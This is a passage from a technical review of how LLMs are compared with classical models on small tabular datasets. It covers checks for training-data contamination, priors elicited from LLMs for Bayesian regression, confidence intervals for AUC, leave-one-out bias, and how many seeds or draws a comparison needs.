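However, the criterion is loose, because a model counts as contaminated if it beats random guessing on the real table at the 1% significance level. A model can sometimes guess correctly without having memorised the table. For example, if a row describes a married person whose relationship is "husband", it can infer that the hidden sex is male. Silvestri and colleagues chose this loose criterion deliberately, and they treat beating baselines that use the frequency of each value as stronger evidence. Their method is better at flagging tables for a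 closer look than at proving that a model has memorised them.

Grushina and colleagues asked the LLMs whether they recognised each table, then had them fill in hidden cells. GPT-4o-mini got 53% of the Adult cells right, against 38.5% for random guesses based on how common each value is. Qwen3-14B did slightly better than chance on a table of telephone customers. In the text, the researchers count two tables as likely leaked, but by their own thresholds only Adult qualifies and the telephone table is merely suspicious.

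The other results don't rule out memorisation of the remaining tables. On the breast cancer table, Qwen3-14B got 1% of the cells right, while random guessing got 38%. A model that named common values would have done far better, so Qwen3-14B probably misunderstood the question or answered in the wrong format.

### New tables and private tables

The most direct remedy is to use tables published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Bigan and Dufour used GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) and Llama 3.3 70B (cutoff December 2023). Their tables were published in January 2024 (sepsis), May 2024 (leukaemia) and March 2025 (stomach cancer).

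This makes memorisation unlikely, though the sepsis table was published only shortly after the training cutoff. A cutoff normally applies to the main body of pretraining text, and developers often continue to train a model afterwards. The GPT-4o version in the study dates from August 2024, after two of the three tables had appeared. The stomach cancer table is the least likely to have been memorised because it came out after both models, and the LLMs had an advantage on it too.

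A newly published table can also contain old data. In one of the eight new tables in TabLens, the task is to classify stars as giants or dwarfs from brightness and distance measurements like those in the Hipparcos catalogue, which dates from 1997. GPT-4o-mini reached an AUC of 0.995 on this task without any labelled rows. Basic astronomy may be enough to explain that score, but the table's publication date alone can't rule out that the model's training data included these stars.

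Comparing old and new tables has another weakness, because the new ones may simply be harder. Grushina and colleagues make this argument about their own results:

| Model | 24 older tables | 8 new tables | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no labelled rows | 0.731 | 0.664 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-14B, no labelled rows | 0.699 | 0.657 | 0.042 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus, 16 labelled rows | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.043 |

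TabPFN can't benefit from memorised text as an LLM can, so its drop suggests that the new tables are harder. Qwen3-14B fell by the same amount, so harder tables would account for its whole drop. GPT-4o-mini fell by 0.024 more than TabPFN. But the paper's text gives different figures for TabPFN, 0.772 and 0.695, which would mean that TabPFN fell further than either LLM.

The argument is reasonable but can't rule out a moderate effect of memorisation. Eight tables are very few when AUCs range from about 0.5 to almost 1. The two kinds of model may also perform poorly on different tables, because TabPFN depends on what 16 rows reveal about the pattern, while an LLM without labelled rows depends on what the column names reveal. To rule out memorisation on a particular table, a researcher would need to combine the comparison with probes or disguised copies of the table.

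Private data avoid the problem of publication dates, but other researchers can't check the results, and privacy rules may forbid sending the rows to a hosted LLM. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) couldn't use their private records of urinary infections in people with dementia as examples in a prompt, so they used an LLM in a way that didn't require showing it patient records. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would remove this restriction.

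### Turning an LLM's beliefs into a prior

Their method gives the classical model the knowledge it lacks. The researcher describes the task and the columns to an LLM and asks how strongly each column should affect the outcome. For each coefficient $b_j$, the LLM returns a best guess $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ that expresses its uncertainty. These define a normal distribution, the prior, which Bayesian logistic regression combines with the labelled rows:

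$$p(\mathbf{b} \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i} \;\times\; \prod_{j} \exp\left(-\frac{(b_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

The first product measures how well the coefficients fit the k labelled rows, and the second how well they agree with the LLM. The most probable coefficients minimise

$$\text{total loss} + \sum_j \frac{(b_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

If every $\mu_j$ is zero and every $\sigma_j$ is the same, this is ordinary logistic regression with an L2 penalty, and scikit-learn's $C$ equals $\sigma^2$. The LLM's prior pulls each coefficient towards the LLM's guess instead of towards zero.

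Take a model with lactate as its only column, measured in standard deviations. The LLM guesses a coefficient of 0.8, give or take 0.5. By bad luck, the ten labelled patients suggest −0.4, with a standard error of 1. If the evidence from the patients is roughly normal, the combined estimate is an average weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance:

$$b = \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + \hat b/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2} = \frac{0.8 \times 4 + (-0.4) \times 1}{4 + 1} = 0.56$$

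With a prior of the same width centred on zero, the result would be −0.08. This is close to zero but has the wrong sign, so the model would rank the patients in reverse order. If sorting by lactate gives an AUC of 0.70, the zero-centred model gets 0.30 and the model with the LLM's prior gets 0.70.

Suppose the data instead come from 100 patients and give a coefficient of 0.5 with a precision of 10. The two estimates become 0.59 and 0.36. Both are positive, so both models have an AUC of 0.70, and the LLM's advice no longer affects the ranking.

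Capstick and colleagues wrote 100 versions of each task description, asked for a prior with each, and mixed the answers. They compared the mixed prior with a standard normal prior on one synthetic and five clinical datasets, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1. At least one of the LLMs gave the best result on every dataset and at every training size.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from infection records that cover 78 people and 371 labelled days. These records are private, so no LLM could have memorised them. With an LLM prior, the model needed about 15 labels to reach the accuracy that it reached with the standard prior 220 days later in the study. On the heart disease data, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned standard normal distributions, so its prior brought no gain.

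They also report that their priors worked better than in-context learning, but this comparison doesn't settle whether a classical model can use an LLM's knowledge better than the LLM itself can. They told GPT-3.5-turbo to imitate a linear model, which it did reliably on only some datasets. The coefficients implied by its predictions were often close to zero, even when its stated beliefs were more informative. A current LLM might do much better if it weren't told to imitate a linear model.

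The standard normal prior is also an easy opponent, because a researcher could let the data determine the width of a zero-centred prior. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, compared LLM priors with the best of several such classical priors. Most of their tests used linear regression, which predicts a number, so they report the root mean squared error (lower is better). With 20 training rows and 100 random splits, the averages were:

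| Data | Best classical prior | LLM prior |
|---|---|---|
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| New York house prices, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the prior for the New York data, and Claude Opus 4.7 supplied the priors for the other three datasets. The New York data contain 1,434 sales from May and June 2026, which neither LLM could have seen. The prior reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 rows, but this advantage had disappeared by 100 rows. On the real California data, the LLM prior did poorly because of a few extreme test points. Without them, it was slightly better than the classical priors.

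Zou and Liu then selected 18 more problems by a fixed rule, so that they couldn't pick favourable ones. With 20 rows, the LLM prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made little difference on eight and raised the error on four, by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were synthetic datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the data had been generated.

The evidence on logistic regression is more limited. On a breast cancer table with 20 rows, Claude's prior reduced the log-loss, a measure of how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, from 0.279 to 0.247. Gemini's prior increased the log-loss by 16%. Claude's improvement is hard to interpret because Garnelo and Czarnecki's probe suggests that an earlier Claude model already had detailed knowledge of a breast cancer table.

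When the researchers removed the names, Claude returned a standard normal prior every time. The benefit therefore depends on the names, but as Zou and Liu point out, this control can't distinguish understanding from recall. For a cleaner test, they invented problems from physics and economics formulas and left the formulas out of the prompt. Gemini gave every relevant coefficient the correct sign and every irrelevant column a coefficient of zero, but its magnitudes were inaccurate.

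LLMs make errors partly because they tend to give each column's relationship to the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes a column's effect with the other columns held fixed. If lactate and low blood pressure often occur together, each looks strongly related to death partly because of the other, and adding both full effects counts the shared part twice. Paraphrasing the prompt or switching to another LLM didn't help much, because the errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99).

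The LLMs' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset. Overconfident wrong guesses do the most damage. In a logistic regression test with randomly chosen true coefficients, Claude's prior raised the log-loss by 0.095 compared with a standard normal prior. Keeping Claude's guesses but setting the prior's width from the training rows reduced this increase to 0.023. A mixture of the LLM's prior and a cautious one, weighted by how well each fits the training rows, halved the remaining increase and kept about 90% of the gain on the diabetes and New York data.

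Other reports of success also need checking against their own tables. Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) state in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* that all their LLM priors for side effects in a cancer trial beat the standard prior, but six of the 12 did worse in their results.

Adding an LLM prior to a benchmark takes little compute. Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 answers came no closer to the true coefficients than a single answer, so one LLM call per table may be enough, whereas in-context learning requires one call for every test patient. The matched protocol applies to an LLM prior as it does to any other baseline.

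## How far the AUC moves by chance

Suppose an LLM and XGBoost get the same ten labelled sepsis patients, and the LLM reaches an AUC of 0.80 on the test patients while XGBoost reaches 0.74. Ten different training patients would have produced a different XGBoost model, and a different test set would have contained easier or harder cases. Before treating the gap of 0.06 as real, a researcher has to know how much each of these changes usually shifts the AUCs.

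### Test rows and training rows

Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, used a simulation to separate the effects of the training rows and the test rows on the AUC. They trained logistic regression on 15 made-up biomarkers 1,000 times, with new training rows each time, and tested the models on either 60 or 10,000 new rows per class. With 10,000 test rows per class, almost all the spread in the AUC comes from the training rows, because the choice of test rows hardly matters. With 60 per class, the choice of test rows also adds to the spread.

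The two variances add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{AUC}) = \sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation, across training draws, of the AUC that each trained model would get on an unlimited test set. $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the typical error from testing a model on a limited number of rows. Adding test rows reduces only $\sigma_{\text{test}}$. Averaging over $R$ training draws that share one test set mainly reduces the training part:

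$$\text{Var}(\text{mean AUC}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{R} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 0.06 and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is 0.037, a single run has a standard deviation of 0.070 and the average of nine draws has one of 0.042. Even a thousand draws would leave it at about 0.037. (The true floor is slightly lower, because differently trained models don't make exactly the same errors on the same rows.)

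The standard deviation across training draws is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence interval. An LLM that gets no labelled rows has the same AUC for every training draw, apart from small differences between repeated calls, so its standard deviation is close to zero. Yet its AUC could easily have been 0.05 higher or lower with other test patients. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a meta-analysis of models for heart valve patients, likewise does not accept standard deviations across folds as confidence intervals.

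Bigan and Dufour measured both parts. The AUC's standard deviation across their nine training sets was about 2 to 15 times smaller for the LLMs than for the classical methods. But the confidence intervals for the mean AUC were about equally wide, presumably because averaging over nine sets had removed most of the variation due to the training set. When they instead estimated the range for a single training set, it was wider for the classical methods. This range matters more than the interval for the mean to a hospital with ten labelled patients, because it has only one training set.

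### The Hanley-McNeil standard error

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the test part that needs only the AUC and the number of cases in each class:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

$A$ is the AUC, $n_+$ is the number of positive test rows and $n_-$ the number of negative ones. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. The formula needs them because pairs that share a patient are not independent. Ten positives and ten negatives make 100 pairs, but they contain far less information than 100 separate pairs would. If the scores follow exponential distributions, both quantities depend only on the AUC:

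$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

For an AUC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and $A^2$ is 0.5625. With ten cases in each class, the numerator is 0.1875 + 9 × 0.0375 + 9 × 0.0804 = 1.248. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives 0.11. The same calculation for other test sets gives:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error at AUC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.112 |
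| 10 | 390 | 0.090 |
| 64 | 336 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.024 |

The precision of the AUC depends mainly on the number of cases in the rarer class. Adding 380 negatives to the smallest test set lowers the standard error only from 0.112 to 0.090, and an unlimited number would lower it no further. A set of 64 positives and 336 negatives, roughly what Bigan and Dufour had for sepsis, gives a less precise AUC than a balanced set half its size, because over 90% of the variance comes from the 64 positives. Bigan and Dufour's three tables all had 400 test patients, but at an AUC of 0.75 the standard error would be 0.042 for leukaemia, with about 49 positives, and 0.024 for stomach cancer, with about 223.

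Many published comparisons have far fewer positives. In *Interpretable Modelling of a Streptococcal Exposure–Associated Neuropsychiatric Profile in a Pediatric Cohort*, Schiopu, Dobre and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise children who met a fixed set of criteria, including severe psychiatric symptoms and a recent streptococcal infection. After they removed three columns that overlapped with the criteria, the AUCs were 0.792 for logistic regression, 0.714 for XGBoost and 0.630 for random forest. The test set had 29 children, only seven of them positive, which gives 154 pairs of one positive and one negative child. Logistic regression ranked 25 more pairs correctly than random forest did. Moving one positive child from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change 22 pairs. Schiopu and colleagues sensibly treat these figures as exploratory and don't claim that one method is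 better.

The formula is a good approximation. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, the standard error for 64 positives and 336 negatives would be about 0.033 instead of 0.037. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on 40 sets of drug-like molecules. The two methods agreed closely, and differed most on the sets with the fewest positives, 8 and 16.

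### Few positives and AUCs near 1

A 95% confidence interval for an AUC $A$ is usually $A \pm 1.96\,SE$, where $SE$ is the standard error. This assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically, which it can't do near 1 because an AUC can't exceed 1. By Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb, the symmetric interval is unreliable if the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs, $m(1-A)$, is below five. Here $m = A(1-A)/SE^2$ is the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision.

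At an AUC of 0.75 with ten cases in each class, $m$ is 15 and the expected number of errors is 3.8, so the symmetric interval, from 0.53 to 0.97, already fails the rule. A better interval uses the logit scale, $\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$, which has no upper limit. The standard error on that scale is $SE/(A(1-A))$, or 0.60, and converting the ends back gives an interval from 0.48 to 0.91. This interval includes 0.5, so it doesn't rule out guessing, whereas the symmetric interval suggests that the model is better than guessing.

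Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, tested how often confidence intervals for the AUC contain the true value. With 20 patients per class and a true AUC of 0.9, three common intervals without a transformation, including one that the statistics program SAS prints, contained it in only 88% to 90% of simulations instead of the intended 95%. The logit interval reached 95% to 96% with balanced classes and fell only slightly short of 95% when one class had nine times as many patients as the other. Kottas and colleagues also tested a shortcut that uses only the AUC and the total number of patients. It worked well for balanced classes, but with the 1:9 ratio its typical coverage fell to 76%, or 78% with a correction for small samples, which makes it unsuitable for rare outcomes.

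The logit interval can't be computed when the AUC is exactly 1, which can easily happen in a tiny test set. Suppose ten patients died and ten survived, and the model ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived. Matching each patient who died with a different survivor gives ten independent pairs, all ranked correctly. The exact 95% binomial interval for ten successes out of ten starts at 0.69, so a perfect AUC on 20 patients is compatible with a mediocre model.

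### Two models on the same rows

When two models predict the same patients, their errors tend to coincide. A patient who dies despite normal laboratory results will probably get a low score from both. Such a patient lowers both AUCs and has little effect on the difference. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the standard method for taking this into account. The variance of the difference, written out in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, is

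$$\text{Var}(\hat A_1 - \hat A_2) = \text{Var}(\hat A_1) + \text{Var}(\hat A_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat A_1, \hat A_2)$$

The covariance is positive if the models find the same patients difficult, so subtracting it makes the interval narrower. DeLong's method estimates all three terms from the share of opposite-class patients against whom each patient is ranked correctly. Here is a made-up case with four deaths and four survivals:

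| Patient | LLM | XGBoost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Death 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Death 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Death 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Survival 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Survival 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Survival 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Survival 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The average over the deaths is the AUC, 0.81 for the LLM and 0.63 for XGBoost, and averaging over the survivals gives the same numbers. The difference is 0.19. To get its variance, take the variance of the last column among the deaths (0.057) and divide it by four, do the same for the survivals (also 0.057), and add the results. This gives 0.029, so the standard error is 0.17. If each model had been tested on its own eight patients, the variances of the two AUCs (0.029 and 0.052) would simply add up, and the standard error would be 0.28. Pairing narrows the 95%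 interval from between −0.37 and 0.74 to between −0.14 and 0.52. (Eight patients are too few for the method in practice, and the example only shows the arithmetic.)

For the sepsis test set, where each AUC has a standard error of about 0.037, the benefit depends on how strongly the two AUCs are correlated:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant gap (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
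| 0 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.05 |

The gap of 0.06 between the LLM and XGBoost would be significant only if the correlation between their AUCs were high, so readers can't judge it from two separate confidence intervals. Testing both models on the same patients also reduces the number of patients needed. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study with separate patients for each model needs 565 positives and 565 negatives per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.75 and 0.80 in a one-sided test. With a correlation of 0.8, each model would need only about a fifth as many, and the same patients could be used for both.

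DeLong's method accounts only for the variation that comes from the test set. Chen and colleagues stress that it compares two fixed models on test data that are independent of the training data. Used this way in their simulations, it gave false positives at close to the intended rate of 5%. But suppose a researcher trains logistic regression on two different sets of ten patients and compares the resulting models on 100,000 others. DeLong's method will almost certainly find a significant difference, correctly, because one model is better than the other. That difference comes from the training patients, since the method is the same. Similarly, a significant result from one training draw shows only that an LLM with these ten examples beats the XGBoost model fitted to them. A claim about the two methods requires several draws and a test that accounts for the variation between them.

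Bigan and Dufour estimated both parts of the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They resampled the patients and the nine training sets 5,000 times and recalculated the mean difference each time. Resampling the patients from one common pool also accounts for the almost complete overlap between the nine test sets.

### Pooled leave-one-out scores

Some errors in the AUC are systematic. A model that predicts only the share of positives in its training data gets a leave-one-out AUC of 0, as in the earlier ten-row example, because leaving out a positive lowers that share. Repeating the experiment doesn't average this error out, because it always goes in the same direction.

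Real models also use the columns, but penalties pull their predictions towards the share of positives. *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 20 rows, five of them labelled positive at random. Logistic regression got a leave-one-out AUC of 0.17 without a penalty and 0 with an L2 penalty.

The bias matters most in tuning. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, published in 2025, reports an experiment with random data, where every penalty strength should get an AUC of 0.5. The leave-one-out AUC was 0 with the strongest penalties and averaged 0.48 with the weakest. A search for the highest AUC would therefore choose a weak penalty even if a stronger one predicted equally well or better. On real data about complications of cancer immunotherapy, leave-one-out also favoured weak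 penalties, with a best AUC of 0.817, while a corrected version favoured much stronger ones, with a best AUC of 0.845.

This bias can make the wrong model look better in a comparison with an LLM. With 10 or 20 patients, Bigan and Dufour tuned only logistic regression, random forest and LightGBM this way, so the LLMs' lead over those three may be partly an artefact. The tuning can't explain the whole result, because with 10 patients the LLMs also beat the tabular foundation models TabPFN and TabICL, which weren't tuned this way.

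There are several remedies:

- Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one positive and one negative at a time and compares only those two scores, which come from the same model. With three positives among 20 rows it requires 51 fits, which is trivial for logistic regression.
- Rebalanced leave-one-out, the correction in the 2025 paper, also removes one random training row of the opposite class, so every model sees the same share of positives.
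- Tuning by the Brier score avoids ranking scores from different models. Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-one-out estimates of it were nearly unbiased.

All of these fail if there is only one positive row, because some or all of the models then train without any positives. The only option left is to fix the hyperparameters in advance.

### Thirteen correct answers against eleven

In *Large Language Model Few-Shot Learning for Predicting Individual Treatment Response*, Ahn, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which autistic adults would become less anxious after six weeks with a mindfulness app. They had data on 73 people from a randomised trial, 32 of whom improved by at least seven points on an anxiety questionnaire. With 70 labelled examples, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.867 and random forest 0.733. They describe the LLM as "significantly outperforming" random forest.

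Both methods got the same seven columns, which is important for a fair comparison. However, Ahn and colleagues chose these columns using models trained on the full data, including the test labels, so both accuracies are probably too high. The prompt also listed the answers as rescaled codes such as "STAI_17=0.67", so what the LLM had learned about anxiety in training was unlikely to improve its predictions.

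The paper doesn't state the size of the test sets. It describes five-fold cross-validation, but that would leave only 58 or 59 people in each training portion, too few for 70 examples. If 70 of the 73 people were used as examples, three were left for testing. Five test sets of three make 15 predictions, and 13/15 is 0.867 and 11/15 is 0.733. The published confidence intervals confirm this. If GPT-4o got everyone right in three sets and made one mistake in each of the other two, the usual t-interval has a lower limit of 0.640, as reported. Scores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 out of three give random forest's lower limit of 0.387.

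The other accuracies fit the same pattern, to within 0.001:

| Labelled examples | People per test set | Random forest correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53 | 196 of 265 | 192 of 265 |
| 30 | 43 | 156 of 215 | 156 of 215 |
| 40 | 33 | 118 of 165 | 116 of 165 |
| 50 | 23 | 87 of 115 | 88 of 115 |
| 60 | 13 | 49 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| 70 | 3 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

GPT-4o's lead was two correct answers with 60 examples and two with 70. It grew from 3 to 13 percentage points only because the test sets shrank. Over all six sizes, random forest got 617 answers right and GPT-4o got 616. (The same people appear many times in these totals, so they aren't suitable for a significance test.)

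Two extra correct answers out of 15 are almost no evidence that GPT-4o is more accurate than random forest. The exact 95% interval for accuracy is 0.60 to 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.45 to 0.92 for random forest. Because both methods predicted the same people, McNemar's test is more appropriate. It uses only the people on whom exactly one method was right. In the best case for GPT-4o, there were two such people and it was right about both. If the methods were equally accurate, the same method would be right about both people half the time (p = 0.5). Every other arrangement gives a higher p-value. To get below 0.05, GPT-4o would have to be right in at least six disagreements and wrong in none. At the rate of two disagreements per 15 people, that would take about 45 people, and considerably more if random forest were right in even a few disagreements.

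The study reports AUCs only for the methods other than the LLM, and these have a related problem. Logistic regression has an AUC of 0.77 with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.81, calculated from the spread across five folds. For 32 positives and 41 negatives, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.057 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.88, almost three times as wide.

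## Repeated seeds and tests of the difference

Comparing two methods requires several draws of the training set, but papers usually report only "five seeds" or "ten seeds", without saying what changed between runs. A seed fixes the random numbers for one part of an experiment, so ten runs with different seeds can all train on the same ten patients.

### What a seed changes

| Random choice | Methods affected | What to do |
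|---|---|---|
| Training draw | All | Vary it, and give each draw to every method |
| Split into training pool and test rows | All | Vary it if the table is large enough |
| Order of the examples in the prompt | LLM | Reshuffle for each draw |
| Internal randomness, such as bootstrap samples or initial weights | Random forest, neural networks, some boosters | Use a new seed for each draw |
| Hyperparameter search | Tuned methods | Rerun it for each draw |
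| Sampling of the LLM's answer | LLM | Set the temperature to 0, or take a new answer for each draw |

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared two of these sources. On a table of 19,020 simulated telescope recordings, XGBoost's AUC had a range of 0.0144 across 50 splits into training and test rows, but only 0.0045 across 50 model seeds on the same split. For random forest, the ranges were 0.0142 and 0.0018. These models had about 15,000 training rows, and the choice of training rows matters far more when there are only ten.

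XGBoost uses the model seed only when it samples rows or columns at random, which it doesn't do by default. With the default settings, ten model seeds produce ten identical AUCs, and the standard deviation of zero can be mistaken for stability.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, studied more sources of variance on five deep-learning tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing a network's initial weights, which is all that many papers vary between runs, generally caused less than half as much. Hyperparameter searches caused about as much as initial weights.

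They also showed why it helps to vary several sources at once. If $v$ is the variance of a single run and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two runs, the average of $R$ runs has the variance

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{v}{R} + \frac{R-1}{R}\,\rho\,v$$

The first term shrinks as $R$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho v$. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a thousand runs reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones. Runs are correlated because they share elements such as a test set or hyperparameters, so varying more of these between runs lowers $\rho$.

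In the experiments, repeated runs that varied only the initial weights were never more informative than about two fully independent runs. Runs that varied everything except the hyperparameter search were as informative as between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs with a single search took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had a new search.

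Searches on ten rows take seconds, so the classical baselines don't need this shortcut. The LLM usually has a similar problem, though, because every draw uses the same hand-written prompt. More draws can't show how much a different wording would have changed the result.

### What five seeds can settle

On one of Hegselmann and colleagues' datasets, the AUC of XGBoost trained on eight labelled rows had a standard deviation of 0.16 over five seeds. The standard error of the mean is therefore $0.16/\sqrt{5} = 0.072$. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, rather than the usual 1.96, or about ±0.20. If the average AUC were 0.65, the interval would run from 0.45 to 0.85. The standard deviation is also uncertain. If the AUCs are roughly normal, its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.46.

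Many tables print a number after "±" without explaining it. It could be any of the following, calculated here for nine independent draws with a standard deviation of 0.08:

| Quantity | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | How much the AUC varies between draws |
| Standard error | 0.027 | How precisely nine draws estimate the average AUC |
| 95% interval for the average | ±0.06 | The plausible range for the average AUC |
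| 95% prediction interval | ±0.19 | The plausible range for the AUC on one new draw |

More draws shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, and here the two differ by a factor of three.

The meaning of "±" can even change within a paper. Grushina and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot average as 0.722 ± 0.008, where 0.008 describes variation between runs. They also give 0.714 ± 0.155 for Qwen3-14B, where 0.155 describes variation between the 32 tables. That variation reflects the mix of easy and hard tables. Readers can't use it to judge whether generation's lead of 0.013 over forward scoring is reliable, because that depends on the 32 paired differences.

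Reporting the best seed creates a bias that grows with the number of seeds tried. If the AUCs are normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.08, the best of five is on average 0.09 above the true mean, and the best of ten is 0.12 above it. Using the best seed for every method doesn't make the comparison fair, because unstable methods gain more. An LLM with a standard deviation of 0.02 would gain only 0.02 on average from five seeds.

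Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of seeds in advance and averaging over all of them. *FORESTLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using an LLM to design decision trees, averaged results over seeds 0 to 9 and gave every method the same partitions.

### Fifty-six draws for a gap of 0.03

The number of draws needed depends on the paired differences. For each draw, subtract XGBoost's AUC from the LLM's, and call the standard deviation of these differences $s_d$. To detect a true average gap of $\delta$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

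$$R = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

draws. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. With $s_d = 0.08$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the result is 55.8, or 56 draws. Other cases are:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Gap of 0.02 | Gap of 0.03 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.08 | 126 | 56 | 21 |
| 0.16 | 503 | 224 | 81 |

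The formula uses the normal distribution, so the smallest numbers should be two or three higher. With nine draws and a standard deviation of 0.08, a test can reliably detect only a gap of roughly 0.08 or more.

With 400 test rows and one call per row, 56 draws require 22,400 LLM calls for each table and training size. At Bigan and Dufour's upper limit of 1.4 cents per call, GPT-4o would cost about $310. At their upper limit of 0.17 cents per call, Llama on rented hardware would cost about $38. Three tables at three training sizes would take about 200,000 calls.

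There is a cheaper way if the LLM varies little between draws. Suppose its AUC has a standard deviation of 0.02, XGBoost's has one of 0.08, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Then

$$s_d = \sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.08^2 - 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.08} = 0.072$$

Almost all of this variation comes from XGBoost, which takes very little compute to rerun. The researcher can run both methods on 20 draws, then XGBoost alone on another 980 from the same pool. The gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.005, compared with 0.010 for 56 paired draws, and the LLM needs only 8,000 calls. The extra draws favour neither method because they follow the same rule as the first 20. This works only if the pool is large enough to supply many different draws, and the researcher has to measure the LLM's spread rather than assume it is small.

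Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to estimate how often one method beats the other in a single run. They recommend calling a method better if its estimated share of wins is reliably above 50% and compatible with at least 75%. By their calculation, 29 runs are enough to detect a true share of 75% with 95% power, but their formula is for unpaired runs. A simple count of wins in matched pairs would require about 40 pairs. In their simulations, comparing only one run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful differences.

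### Dividing the calls between draws and test rows

The calculations so far ignore the error from the test rows. If the LLM and XGBoost have AUCs with a correlation of 0.5 on 400 sepsis patients, the choice of patients alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.037. Adding 56 draws with a standard deviation of 0.08 gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{56} + 0.037^2} = 0.038$$

The 95% interval is therefore still about ±0.08. The 56 draws can establish a gap of 0.03 for these 400 patients, but not for sepsis patients in general.

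With a fixed budget, the researcher has to trade draws against test rows. Under the same assumptions, 3,600 calls give:

| Design | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 4 draws, the same 900 test rows | 0.047 |
| 9 draws, the same 400 test rows | 0.046 |
| 36 draws, the same 100 test rows | 0.075 |
| 36 draws, each with 100 rows from a test pool of 800 | 0.032 |

If every draw uses the same test rows, nine draws with 400 rows are close to the best choice. Bigan and Dufour used this design for each table and training size. Testing on a different part of a larger pool each time is better, because the errors from the test rows then partly average out. Both methods still have to predict the same rows within each draw, and each set of 100 should contain the same number of positives. The stomach cancer table, with 462 patients, is too small to supply the 800 test rows this requires, but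 the sepsis table, with 1,205, could.

### Overlapping splits and the Nadeau-Bengio correction

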